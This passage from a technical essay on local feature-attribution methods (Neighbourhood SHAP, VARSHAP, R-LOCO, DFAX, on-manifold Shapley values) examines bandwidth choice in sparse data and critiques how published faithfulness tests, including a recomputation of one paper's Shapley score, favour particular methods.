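The theorem doesn't apply when the reference distribution lies entirely inside the neighbourhood, because that violates Assumption 1. The exponential weights in Neighbourhood SHAP never reach zero, so the theorem applies at every bandwidth as long as some reference point lies outside the neighbourhood. Small weights do make distant parts of the model less influential. Moving the 52-year-old's attribution by 2 points took a 20-point change there when the distant group had 10% of the weight, and would take a 200,000-point change if it had 0.001%.

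The theorem doesn't cover VARSHAP or R-LOCO. Their values don't sum to a difference between predictions, so the methods aren't complete in the required sense.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still fail the tests. For example, the theorem wouldn't cover a method that gave every feature zero, because that method would not be complete. The table shows the results of several methods for the 52-year-old in the three age models.

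| Method | Rising | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, reference evenly spread from 50 to 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VARSHAP, standard deviation of half a year | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| R-LOCO, cluster evenly spread from 50 to 54 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value, single reference point at 50 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the local reference is evenly spread, the effects of younger and older neighbours cancel and the attribution is zero for every model. Neighbourhood SHAP's weights have the same effect if ages are evenly spread wherever the weights are not negligible. VARSHAP distinguishes the flat model from the others, as the spurious-features task requires, but squaring removes the direction, so the rising and falling models get the same values. R-LOCO also gives those two models the same values.

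VARSHAP has no guarantee on the spurious-features task either. Suppose one model is constant within three standard deviations of the instance and jumps to a new value beyond that, where about 0.3% of the draws land, while another model slopes steadily. If the jump is about 19 times the sloping model's change over one standard deviation, the two models have the same variance and therefore the same VARSHAP value. As with exponential weights, this requires a fairly extreme model.

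*Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a method for finding which parts of an input matter to a large model. It names the theorem as a main motivation for building a method that satisfies neither completeness nor linearity. The table suggests that developers also need to check which questions the new scores can be used to answer.

The single reference point at 50 gives the right sign in all three models because, by completeness, the attribution equals the prediction at 52 minus the prediction at 50. That difference is what someone asking about the change wants to know. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) extends the idea to changes in several features at once. The user picks a target input with the desired outcome, and the method divides the change in output among the features by treating small steps from the original input to the target as the players. If the target is close enough that every mixture of the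 two inputs lies in the neighbourhood, the result depends only on local behaviour.

### Running the model instead

With one feature, comparing the instance with a single nearby point amounts to running the model twice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model directly on the inputs needed to complete it. For the loan applicant without savings, running the model once with a card debt of $2,000 would show that paying off $200 is enough.

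Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on random queries works for the spurious-features task if the model's maximum steepness is known. The test never rejects a constant model, so its specificity is 1, and its sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of queries grows.

In the age example, suppose the output can't change by more than one point per year, and the user wants to detect any difference of at least half a point at any age from 50 to 54. If the output differs by half a point at some age, it must also differ throughout the half-year on one side of that age. A random query in the four-year range has at least a one in eight chance of landing there, so 20 queries detect the difference at least 93% of the time, and 35 detect it at least 99% of the time. With one feature, evenly spaced queries are better. Nine queries half a year apart always detect the difference, because one of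 them is within three months of the age in question, where the output must differ by at least a quarter of a point.

By comparison, the earlier estimate of Shapley values from 1,000 coalitions took 100,000 runs.

Direct queries also have limits. The number needed grows quickly if several features can change together. For example, a grid of nine values for each of six features has 531,441 points. The guarantee depends on knowing the maximum steepness, which few developers could state for a neural network. A rejected applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so the lender has to choose the queries and report the answers.

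A single answer also covers only the input that somebody tried. Günther and colleagues distinguish a counterfactual that gives a different decision from the nearest input that does. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every smaller change leaves the decision unchanged. Without that guarantee, an applicant who hears that paying off $200 would be enough can't tell whether $100 would also be enough. They also can't be sure that $300 would work, unless the lender adds that the score never falls as debt decreases.

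## How large a neighbourhood to use where data are sparse

A local reference distribution averages over many neighbours, so someone has to decide how far away a neighbour may be. This choice matters most for unusual instances, which have few close neighbours. If a lender instead reports the score for one changed input, the applicant knows which input the score refers to.

The curved model $f(x) = 2x - x^2/2$ with standard normal data shows how much can depend on it. At $x = 3$, Neighbourhood SHAP with a bandwidth of $\sigma$ gives

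$$\phi = \frac{\sigma^2(2\sigma^2 - 5)}{(2 + \sigma^2)^2}$$

The table also shows where the average reference point lies and the effective sample size for 2,000 reference points, which measures how many of them contribute substantially.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Average reference point for $x = 3$ | Attribution at $x = 3$ | Effective sample size at $x = 3$ | Effective sample size at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
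| 0.1 | 2.99 | −0.01 | 2 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | −0.22 | 21 | 916 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 135 | 1,491 |
| 2 | 1.00 | +0.33 | 891 | 1,886 |
| 3 | 0.55 | +0.97 | 1,529 | 1,967 |
| no limit | 0 | +2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The sign changes at $\sigma \approx 1.6$, and increasing the bandwidth from 1 to 2 exactly reverses the attribution. As in the bicycle example, both values are correct, because each comes from comparing the prediction with a different group. Making the bandwidth very small doesn't resolve the choice between them, because the attribution then shrinks to zero.

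### How many neighbours there really are

Of 2,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 766 lie within half a unit of 0 and only about 12 within half a unit of 3. The effective sample size turns this scarcity into one number:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of points when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one point has all the weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain that it is usually interpreted as the number of points drawn directly from the neighbourhood that would give an equally precise estimate. They also warn that the formula does not depend on the function being averaged, so the same weights can work well for one function and badly for another.

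That warning applies here, because with a bandwidth of 0.5 the effective sample size is 43 times smaller at 3 than at 0. If the model varied equally in both places, the standard error of the attribution would be 6.6 times larger at 3. It is only three times larger, rising from about 0.016 to 0.048, because the curve is less steep there. With 2,000 reference points, this is precise enough to establish that the attribution of −0.22 is negative. With 100, the effective sample size at 3 is about 1, and the attribution may depend almost entirely on one data point.

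More features make this much worse. With ten independent features, even an instance at the centre of the data has almost no neighbours at a bandwidth of 0.5. That bandwidth keeps 46% of the sample there for one feature, but only $0.458^{10}$, or 0.04%, for ten, which is 0.8 of a point out of 2,000. (This figure uses the average weights in the population. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula never gives less than 1 for a real set of weights, however poor the estimate.) The nearest of the 2,000 points is typically 1.1 standard deviations from the centre, more than twice the bandwidth.

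Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that attributions vary more with small bandwidths where data are sparse, and they caution that Euclidean distance can mislead in high dimensions. They suggest using a random forest to measure distance instead. This could help if only a few features matter to the prediction, since the others can then have little effect on the distance.

Their supplement shows the instability in several examples. For the simplest possible model, $f(x) = x$, the attributions become unstable at the edges of the data when the bandwidth is small. In the step model, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives $x_2$ a highly variable attribution at extreme values of $x_1$, although a local linear fit is more variable still. For the hour in their bicycle model, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give a standard error of about 582 rentals at the narrow end, falling to 131 as the bandwidth grows, compared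 with 128 for the marginal Shapley value. The model's prediction for that hour was only 111 rentals. (Even 128 seems too large for a standard error from 2,000 reference points, so I would trust the direction of the change more than the figures.)

LIME has a similar problem. Gaudel et al. (*s-LIME*, 2022) found that LIME's coefficients for a wine classifier all became zero at a bandwidth of 0.1. They call this the "paradox of small bandwidth". As with images, the likely cause is LIME's penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg show that this penalty matters more at small bandwidths.

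### Letting the bandwidth vary

The obvious remedy is to use a wider bandwidth where data are sparse. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing the bandwidth so that the closest 25% of reference points get no more than 75% of the weight. In the curved model, this rule allows a bandwidth of 0.41 at $x = 0$ but requires at least 1.73 at $x = 3$. With the wider bandwidth, the attribution at $x = 3$ is +0.12, whereas a fixed bandwidth of 0.5 gave −0.22. The average reference point is then at 1.2, on the other side of the peak from $x = 3$.

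*Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings* (2026) uses another rule for its local regressions, setting the bandwidth to the distance within which a quarter of the reference points lie. Using that distance as $\sigma$ here gives a bandwidth of 2.33 and a different attribution, +0.57. Both rules reduce the noise, but they do it by making the comparison with much of the population instead of with close neighbours.

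Statisticians have faced this trade-off in prediction for decades, and they usually choose a bandwidth by cross-validation. They try several and keep the one that best predicts held-out data. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) also describes methods that choose a separate bandwidth for each point by balancing estimates of bias and variance. Attributions can't be cross-validated this way because there are no held-out attributions to predict. One can estimate how noisy an attribution is at each bandwidth, but its bias is undefined until someone decides which neighbourhood it should describe. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is also no widely accepted criterion for choosing LIME's kernel width on real data.

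Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose plotting the attributions over bandwidths from zero to three times the number of features. This seems better than any automatic rule. For the instance at 3, the plot would show a small negative value turning positive at a bandwidth of 1.6, so a reader could see that the two comparisons give opposite signs. I would add the effective sample size to the plot, because without it a reader can't tell whether the values at narrow bandwidths reflect the model or just two or three data points.

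### Making up the neighbours

Methods that perturb the instance can generate as many points as they need, even where data are sparse. VARSHAP can draw as many Gaussian samples around $x = 3$ as around $x = 0$, and they stay centred on the instance instead of being pulled towards the mean. Drawing more samples reduces the noise. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), about 1,000 samples were enough in practice to explain predictions on a census dataset, although the paper's theoretical guarantee would require about $10^{11}$.

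Extra samples only give a more precise measurement of the model's output. If the model had 12 training examples near 3, its slope there may be an accident of training, and more queries won't change that. This is a problem for someone who hopes to learn about the world from the model, though not for an applicant facing its decision.

Perturbation can also take the model outside its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where a method that varies the two independently will need predictions for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch also trained random forests on 200 points with two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. The forests approximated the true relationship where there were data, but in the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, their predictions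 depended on both features. A method that uses predictions from those corners will therefore credit the irrelevant feature. That credit correctly describes the model, but only for inputs that hardly ever occur.

How much extrapolation distorts SHAP values depends on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports SHAP values for three models of Boston house prices. A linear regression with pairwise interactions had the highest $R^2$ of the three on test data. For a house that it priced at $6,000, the property-tax rate got an attribution of $448,000, and the calculation included a predicted price of about minus $1 million. Extrapolation had little effect for the neural network and the random forest. A forest averages the prices in its training data, so it can't predict a negative price.

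Small perturbations are safer than mixtures of distant data points, but they can still produce unrealistic queries. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, changing one of them by 0.3 standard deviations moves a point about two standard deviations in the direction where the data vary least. Unrealistic queries also make explanations easier to manipulate, because *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that changing the model's outputs away from the data can change an explanation without changing any prediction on the data.

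One compromise is to build the neighbourhood from real data points. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), which studies frost prediction, uses the central members of nearby clusters, so that the neighbourhood reflects the data and stays close to the instance. It recommends at least 100 points per neighbourhood. For a rare event, however, even the nearest clusters may be far from the instance.

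### On-manifold Shapley values

Frye and colleagues had already proposed a way to avoid unrealistic inputs in 2020. Their on-manifold Shapley values are conditional Shapley values, for which they developed two practical methods of estimation. (The "manifold" is the part of the input space where real data lie.)

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on outliers. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold values failed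 far less often. The marginal values failed because mixing features from different points creates new outliers, so the model's output was already high before the first five features were known.

Here the researchers knew the true distribution and could sample from it. With real data, one has to learn it. Their first method trains a generative model to fill in the unknown features. Their second trains a network to predict the original model's output from whichever features are known. The second was more accurate on all four datasets they tried and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations, but it needs retraining for every model to be explained.

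Either way, as Sarpong and Commey point out, someone must now check the validity of an additional model. Checking is hardest for unusual instances. To fill in the missing features of a person with a very rare combination of age and income, the generative model needs examples of such people. There are few, so the shortage of neighbours remains, but it is harder to see because it is now inside the generative model.

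On-manifold values are not local either. The switching model's features are independent, so its on-manifold values equal the marginal ones, and the unused $X_3$ still receives credit.

### Using only real data

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, November 2025) goes further. It proposes that an attribution is valid only if it is built from an unmodified dataset, without synthetic or mixed inputs. LIME and the usual forms of SHAP don't meet this requirement. Methods that fit a linear model to real neighbours do, and so do Shapley values computed by retraining the model for every coalition, but that retraining takes far too much computation for most models.

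Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP can describe a model's behaviour across the entire input space, but they seem too quick to conclude that few people need this. The applicant who asks about paying off $200, for example, wants the model's output for an input that may not be in any dataset.

Their own method, DFAX, uses the data points and the model's predicted classes. For each feature, it estimates how common the instance's value is among points with the same predicted class, and subtracts how common it is among all the other points. If most refused applicants have been bankrupt and few accepted ones have, bankruptcy gets a high score for a refused applicant who has been bankrupt. DFAX never queries the model, and it scores one feature at a time, which avoids the shortage of neighbours that comes with many features.

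Data are still scarce in the tails, and this produces an odd result. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever a standard normal feature is positive. It treats $x = 0.5$ and $x = 3$ alike, but before any smoothing, DFAX gives the feature a score of 0.70 at the first and 0.009 at the second, because values near 3 are rare even among the "yes" cases. DFAX scores tend to shrink with distance from the mean, while marginal Shapley values tend to grow.

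Looking at one feature at a time also hides interactions. If the classifier outputs "yes" when two independent, symmetric features have the same sign, each feature has the same distribution in both classes, so both get a score of zero. A copy of an important feature gets the same score as the original, even if the classifier doesn't use the copy.

DFAX also needs a bandwidth. Li and Ting tuned it for each dataset and chose values ranging from about 0.007 to 22 standard deviations. The largest is wide enough to cover practically all the data.

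Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets by hiding features in order of importance and measuring how fast the predicted probability fell, then by revealing them in the same order. In the revealing test, DFAX averaged 0.77, compared with 0.55 for SHAP and 0.58 for a random ranking (higher is better). However, they hid features by replacing them with random numbers, which creates the kind of input they reject. They reply that their requirement covers how one builds an explanation, not how one evaluates it. This is consistent, but it is strange to score an explanation using the model's output on unrealistic inputs if that output is irrelevant to the explanation.

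### Borrowing from distant members of a region

R-LOCO's clusters offer another way around the shortage of nearby data because, as Amoukou and Brunel note, their members needn't be close together in the input space. In the switching model, R-LOCO can use about 1,000 of 2,000 data points for an instance with negative $x_6$, however extreme its other features are. By contrast, a local reference with a bandwidth of 0.2 has an effective sample size of about 0.1 at the instance $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$, calculated with average weights. Estimating its tiny attributions well would require millions of data points.

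Borrowing works here because the model applies the same formula to the distant members. In the curved model, however, no two points have the same slope. A region past the peak at 2 would contain about 46 of the 2,000 points, most of them close to the peak. Their average slope is −0.37, which has the right sign for the instance at 3 but is much less steep than its actual slope of −1.

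## What comparative tests show about local faithfulness

Researchers who propose a new attribution method usually report a test in which it beats SHAP. They call the new method more faithful, meaning it better reflects how the model produces its outputs. But nobody knows the correct attributions for a model trained on real data, so every test has to compare the attributions with a substitute, and the choice of substitute often determines in advance which method will win.

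### Predicting outputs near the instance

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested whether Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives nearby reference points more weight, helps to predict a model's output near the instance. They used the attributions as an additive model, starting from the average output under the reference distribution and adding the attribution of each feature that keeps the instance's value. They filled in the other features from nearby data points and compared the sum with an XGBoost model's output. On four datasets, over 400 runs, attributions with a small bandwidth predicted the output in small neighbourhoods significantly better than attributions with a large bandwidth. The gain was larger for datasets with few features, probably because distances become less meaningful as features are added.

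This test is based on the assumption that an attribution should compare the instance with nearby data. KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by minimising nearly the same error that the test measures, so a version fitted to nearby data should score best when tested on nearby data.

An explanation can also beat marginal SHAP on this test while containing very little information about the model. Suppose again that each year of age adds half a point, so a 90-year-old's output is 45 and the average output is 25. An 88-year-old neighbour's output is 44. With age unknown, marginal SHAP predicts 25, a squared error of 361. An explanation that starts from 45 and gives age an attribution of zero has a squared error of 1.

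Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also ran a masking test on handwritten digits. They blacked out the pixels that counted against an 8 and measured how far the model's odds of a 3 moved. The odds moved further with neighbourhood Shapley values than with ordinary ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

### VARSHAP's average rank

Gajewski and colleagues compared VARSHAP, which divides up the variance of the output near the instance, with KernelSHAP and LIME. They trained two neural networks and a random forest on each of three datasets, which were digit images, wine quality data and Parkinson's disease data. The two best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39 among eight competitors. KernelSHAP averaged 3.74 when it drew unknown features from the data and 4.86 when it set them to zero. Three versions of LIME averaged between 5.51 and 5.81.

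These averages combine three kinds of metric:

- **Faithfulness** metrics replace features and look at the output. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of six features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the change in output. Faithfulness estimate does the same for single features. Monotonicity correlation checks whether features with larger attributions are also those whose random replacement disturbs the output more.
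- **Robustness** metrics measure how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly.
- **Complexity** metrics reward explanations that give most of the credit to a few features.

Gajewski and colleagues ran each faithfulness metric twice, once with random replacement values and once with a fixed "black" value, the equivalent of a black pixel. The table shows the average of their published ranks within each group, where a lower rank is better.

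| Method | Faithfulness, random values | Faithfulness, black value | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, $\sigma = 0.6$ | 2.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| KernelSHAP, values from data | 2.1 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LIME, sparsity 1.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

With random replacement values, KernelSHAP on real data ranks first on all three faithfulness metrics. (The paper says VARSHAP leads in monotonicity correlation, but the ranks it reports are 2.00 for KernelSHAP and 2.50 for the best VARSHAP version.) With the black value, LIME ranks first on all three and KernelSHAP on real data ranks last on two. The two versions of KernelSHAP also swap places, each doing better when the replacement values resemble its own reference. So these metrics mostly depend on a contrast with a reference that the tester chooses. None of them measures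 the effect of a small change in a feature.

About two thirds of VARSHAP's lead over KernelSHAP comes from the complexity metrics. This share is calculated from the individual ranks, which average 4.12 for KernelSHAP, rather than the 3.74 given in the overall ranking. VARSHAP has a built-in advantage on these metrics because it squares effects. If a linear model has slopes of 2 and 1 and both features vary equally, splitting the credit in proportion to the slopes gives 67 to 33, while VARSHAP gives 80 to 20. The VARSHAP split looks simpler but contains no extra information about the model.

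The robustness metrics have a similar weakness, since an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score.

### Finding the features in use

Because there was no ground truth to test against, Amoukou and Brunel built models whose formulas they knew. The first is the switching model. The second also switches between two formulas, but with squares and square roots in them. The third is a sum of products such as $X_1X_2$, and two features turn these products on and off.

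If $k$ features enter the active formula, the score is the fraction of them that are among the $k$ largest attributions in absolute value. Amoukou and Brunel left out the features that determine which formula is active and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Method | Switching model | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
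| LOCO, averaged over all data | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Marginal Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

This score is based on the assumption that an attribution should describe the model near the instance, or at least the formula the model uses there. Someone who wants to contrast the instance with the population has no reason to accept that assumption. The gradient would score 100% on the switching model, but Amoukou and Brunel didn't include it or any Shapley method with a local reference.

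The results don't show that R-LOCO works because it clusters by losses. When Amoukou and Brunel clustered the inputs instead, the score on the switching model was still 89%, even though those clusters followed the switch poorly. With exact predictors, using each instance's own losses would score 100% without any clusters, since leaving out an unused feature doesn't change the loss.

### Rechecking the 41%

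The score for Shapley values on the switching model looks too low. The exact values derived earlier for the negative side of the switch are $0.75x_1$, $0.75x_2$, $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$, with zero for $X_5$. $X_1$ misses the top two only if at least two of $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ outrank it. If $|x_1|$ is above 1/3, as it is for two thirds of instances, neither $X_3$ nor $X_4$ can outrank it, so it always makes the top two. For the remaining third, it does so with an average probability of 7/18. The expected score is therefore

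$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{7}{18} = \tfrac{43}{54} \approx 80\%$$

A random ranking of the five features would score 40%, almost the same as the published figure.

The description of the experiment doesn't explain the difference. Amoukou and Brunel say they used the exact explainer in the shap package, with a held-out part of the data as the reference, and ranked absolute values. A finite reference sample adds some noise, but even with 100 points, a feature's mean would typically be off by only about 0.06. Leaving $X_6$ in the ranking would lower the expected score only to about 70%. Ranking signed values by mistake would lower it to about 47%, still above 41%.

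The other two scores for Shapley values also look too low. In the model with squares and roots, every feature in use has an unused counterpart that enters the other formula in the same way but gets only a third of the weight, so the score must be above 50%, higher than the reported 30%. In the third model, each feature in a product gets 5/12 of the product's value when the product is switched on and 1/12 when it is off. This difference outweighs the differences between the coefficients, so the score should also exceed 50%. The paper's text gives a range of 30% to 66% for Shapley values and LIME, but no score for either in its table exceeds 53%. An error in the code or the table seems likely, but the paper alone doesn't show which.

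LIME's 53% on the switching model is believable. Its coefficients, shown earlier, give the two formulas almost equal weight, so it should score only slightly above the 50% expected from a random ranking of $X_1$ to $X_4$.

Amoukou and Brunel's main point holds after the correction, because exact Shapley values still miss a fifth of the features in use. But R-LOCO's lead on this model shrinks from 56 percentage points to 17.

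### Masking features with zeros

For their tests on real data, Amoukou and Brunel trained XGBoost models on a diabetes dataset and on California house prices. They zeroed the features with the largest attributions and measured how much the model's average error rose, then did the same for the features with the smallest attributions. If the attributions rank the features well, the error should rise a lot in the first case and only a little in the second.

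On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did best throughout, followed by the regional trees of Laberge and colleagues. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within each cluster did no better than ordinary SHAP. On the house prices, R-LOCO did best for the three most important features and the trees did slightly better after that. R-LOCO also did best when the least important features were set to zero instead.

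Setting a feature to zero compares the instance with a fixed reference point, so this test also relies on a contrast. In a linear model, zeroing the feature changes the prediction by $w_jx_j$, which is exactly the Shapley value with a single reference at zero. In the curved model $2x - x^2/2$, zeroing the feature at $x = 3$ lowers the output from 1.5 to 0. By this test, the feature therefore raises the output, although a small increase in $x$ from 3 lowers it.

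The meaning of zero also depends on how one scales the data. If every feature has a mean of zero, masking a feature with zero replaces it with its average. Otherwise, setting a house's latitude and longitude to zero places it in the Atlantic off West Africa, far from any house used to train a model of Californian prices.

The error measure also suits R-LOCO, because Amoukou and Brunel compared the masked predictions with the true outcomes, and R-LOCO ranks features by how much worse predictions are without them. SHAP ranks features by their contribution to the model's output, whether or not that output is accurate.

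### A system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) judge each kind of method by its own standard in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. Because the system's equations are known, they could calculate exactly how a small change in the starting state alters the true state a short time later.

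They built three references from these derivatives. The first is the plain derivative, for comparison with the gradient. The second multiplies the derivative by the state, to match methods with an implicit baseline of zero. The third adds up derivatives along a straight line from the mean state, for comparison with Integrated Gradients and with exact Shapley values that use the mean state as their only baseline.

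Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Apart from one variant, the sizes of the attributions correlated with those of the reference at 0.86–0.99 for matched pairs and 0.19–0.33 for mismatched ones. Signs agreed in 90–100% of cases for matched pairs and 65–76% for mismatched ones. A researcher using only the plain derivative as a reference would have concluded that Shapley values were unfaithful, and one using only the third reference would have concluded the same about gradients.

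The match is less exact for Shapley values than for gradients. The third reference follows the formula for Integrated Gradients, which can differ from Shapley values when features interact. Higgs and colleagues could have computed exact Shapley values for the system itself by running the true equations on mixed states.

All three references also describe the physical system, not the network. The gradient is by definition the network's slope, so if it disagrees with the physical derivative, the network has learned the wrong slope, but the explanation is still faithful to the network. This seems to happen in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecast well but its attributions agreed least with their references. Low forecast error is therefore weak evidence that a network responds to small changes as the real system does.

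Higgs and colleagues also object to robustness metrics. In a system near a tipping point, a small change in the input can have a large effect, and the explanation should change too.

### Components of a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* calls an attribution local if it applies to a single sentence. Its SHAP values are not local in the stricter sense, because the reference is a sample of 100 other sentences. The study used film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. It trained simple classifiers to detect positive reviews from components of the model's internal activity, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. It then set components to zero one at a time and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

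For a linear classifier, attributions for the individual sentence had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured effects of removing components, compared with −0.27 for attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences. At least some of this apparent advantage in ranking components by importance arose because many components with large averages were inactive in the sentence, and removing an inactive component does nothing. The table shows the correlations among active components only.

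| What the attribution should predict | Classifier | Individual sentence | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Linear | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of the effect | Neural network | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of the effect | Linear | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of the effect | Neural network | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The individual attributions do clearly better than the averaged ones on direction, but mainly because the averages do worse than chance. For a linear classifier, a component's averaged attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly sampling noise. All the sentences tested share the same averages, so one unlucky sample could produce a negative correlation in most of them.

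In a test closer to the question of small changes, the study added a modest amount to each of 116 components in turn instead of removing them. The linear classifier's weights, which are its slopes, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, while averaged SHAP values had −0.05. For the size of the effect, the correlation was higher for SHAP, at 0.26 against 0.10. These results fit the view that slopes predict direction better, though averaged SHAP values with noisy signs are a weak comparison.

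Another test in the study used edited sentences, so the cause of the change was known. When the edit added a sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the components whose activity had changed, where 0.5 is chance. For deletions, it scored 0.52. Individual and averaged attributions both scored 0.79 for additions, so this test gives no reason to prefer the individual ones.

All of these tests set a component to a new value and measure the effect on the language model, but SHAP explained a separate classifier. A low correlation could mean either that SHAP's attributions were inaccurate for the classifier or that the classifier relied on components that the language model hardly uses for sentiment.

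### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would first specify which question the attributions should answer. If the question is how small changes to the input affect the output, researchers can run the model at nearby points and check whether each attribution predicts the direction of the change. If the question is how a prediction compares with those for a given population, exact Shapley values are one definition of the answer, and under that definition a test can measure only how well software estimates them.

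All the methods should explain the same model and instances with the same number of model runs, and any neighbourhoods they use should be the same size. The comparison should include the gradient, a random ranking and a list of zeros, because zeros can predict nearby outputs well. It should also score direction and size separately.

None of the five studies breaks its results down by the instance's distance from the centre of the data. Higgs and colleagues come closest by plotting the error at each point against how unevenly the system stretches small changes there. The unstable region lies near the centre in two of the three variables, so this unevenness partly tracks distance from the centre but doesn't isolate it.

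The switching model shows why a single overall distance wouldn't be enough. The table gives the expected score of exact Shapley values when two of the first four features are at a given distance from their means and the other two can be anywhere.

| Distance from the mean | Both used features at this distance | Both unused features at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 90% |
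| 0.5 | 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% |

The ranking gets better as the features that the model uses move farther from their means, and worse as the unused features do. If all four features move twice as far from their means, the two effects cancel and the ranking stays the same, but the credit for each unused feature doubles. Amoukou and Brunel's score depends only on the ranking, so it would not detect this growth. Their other measure, the share of the total credit that goes to unimportant features, would not detect it either, because every attribution doubles. To detect it, a test has to measure the size of the unused features' attributions in the units of the model's output.
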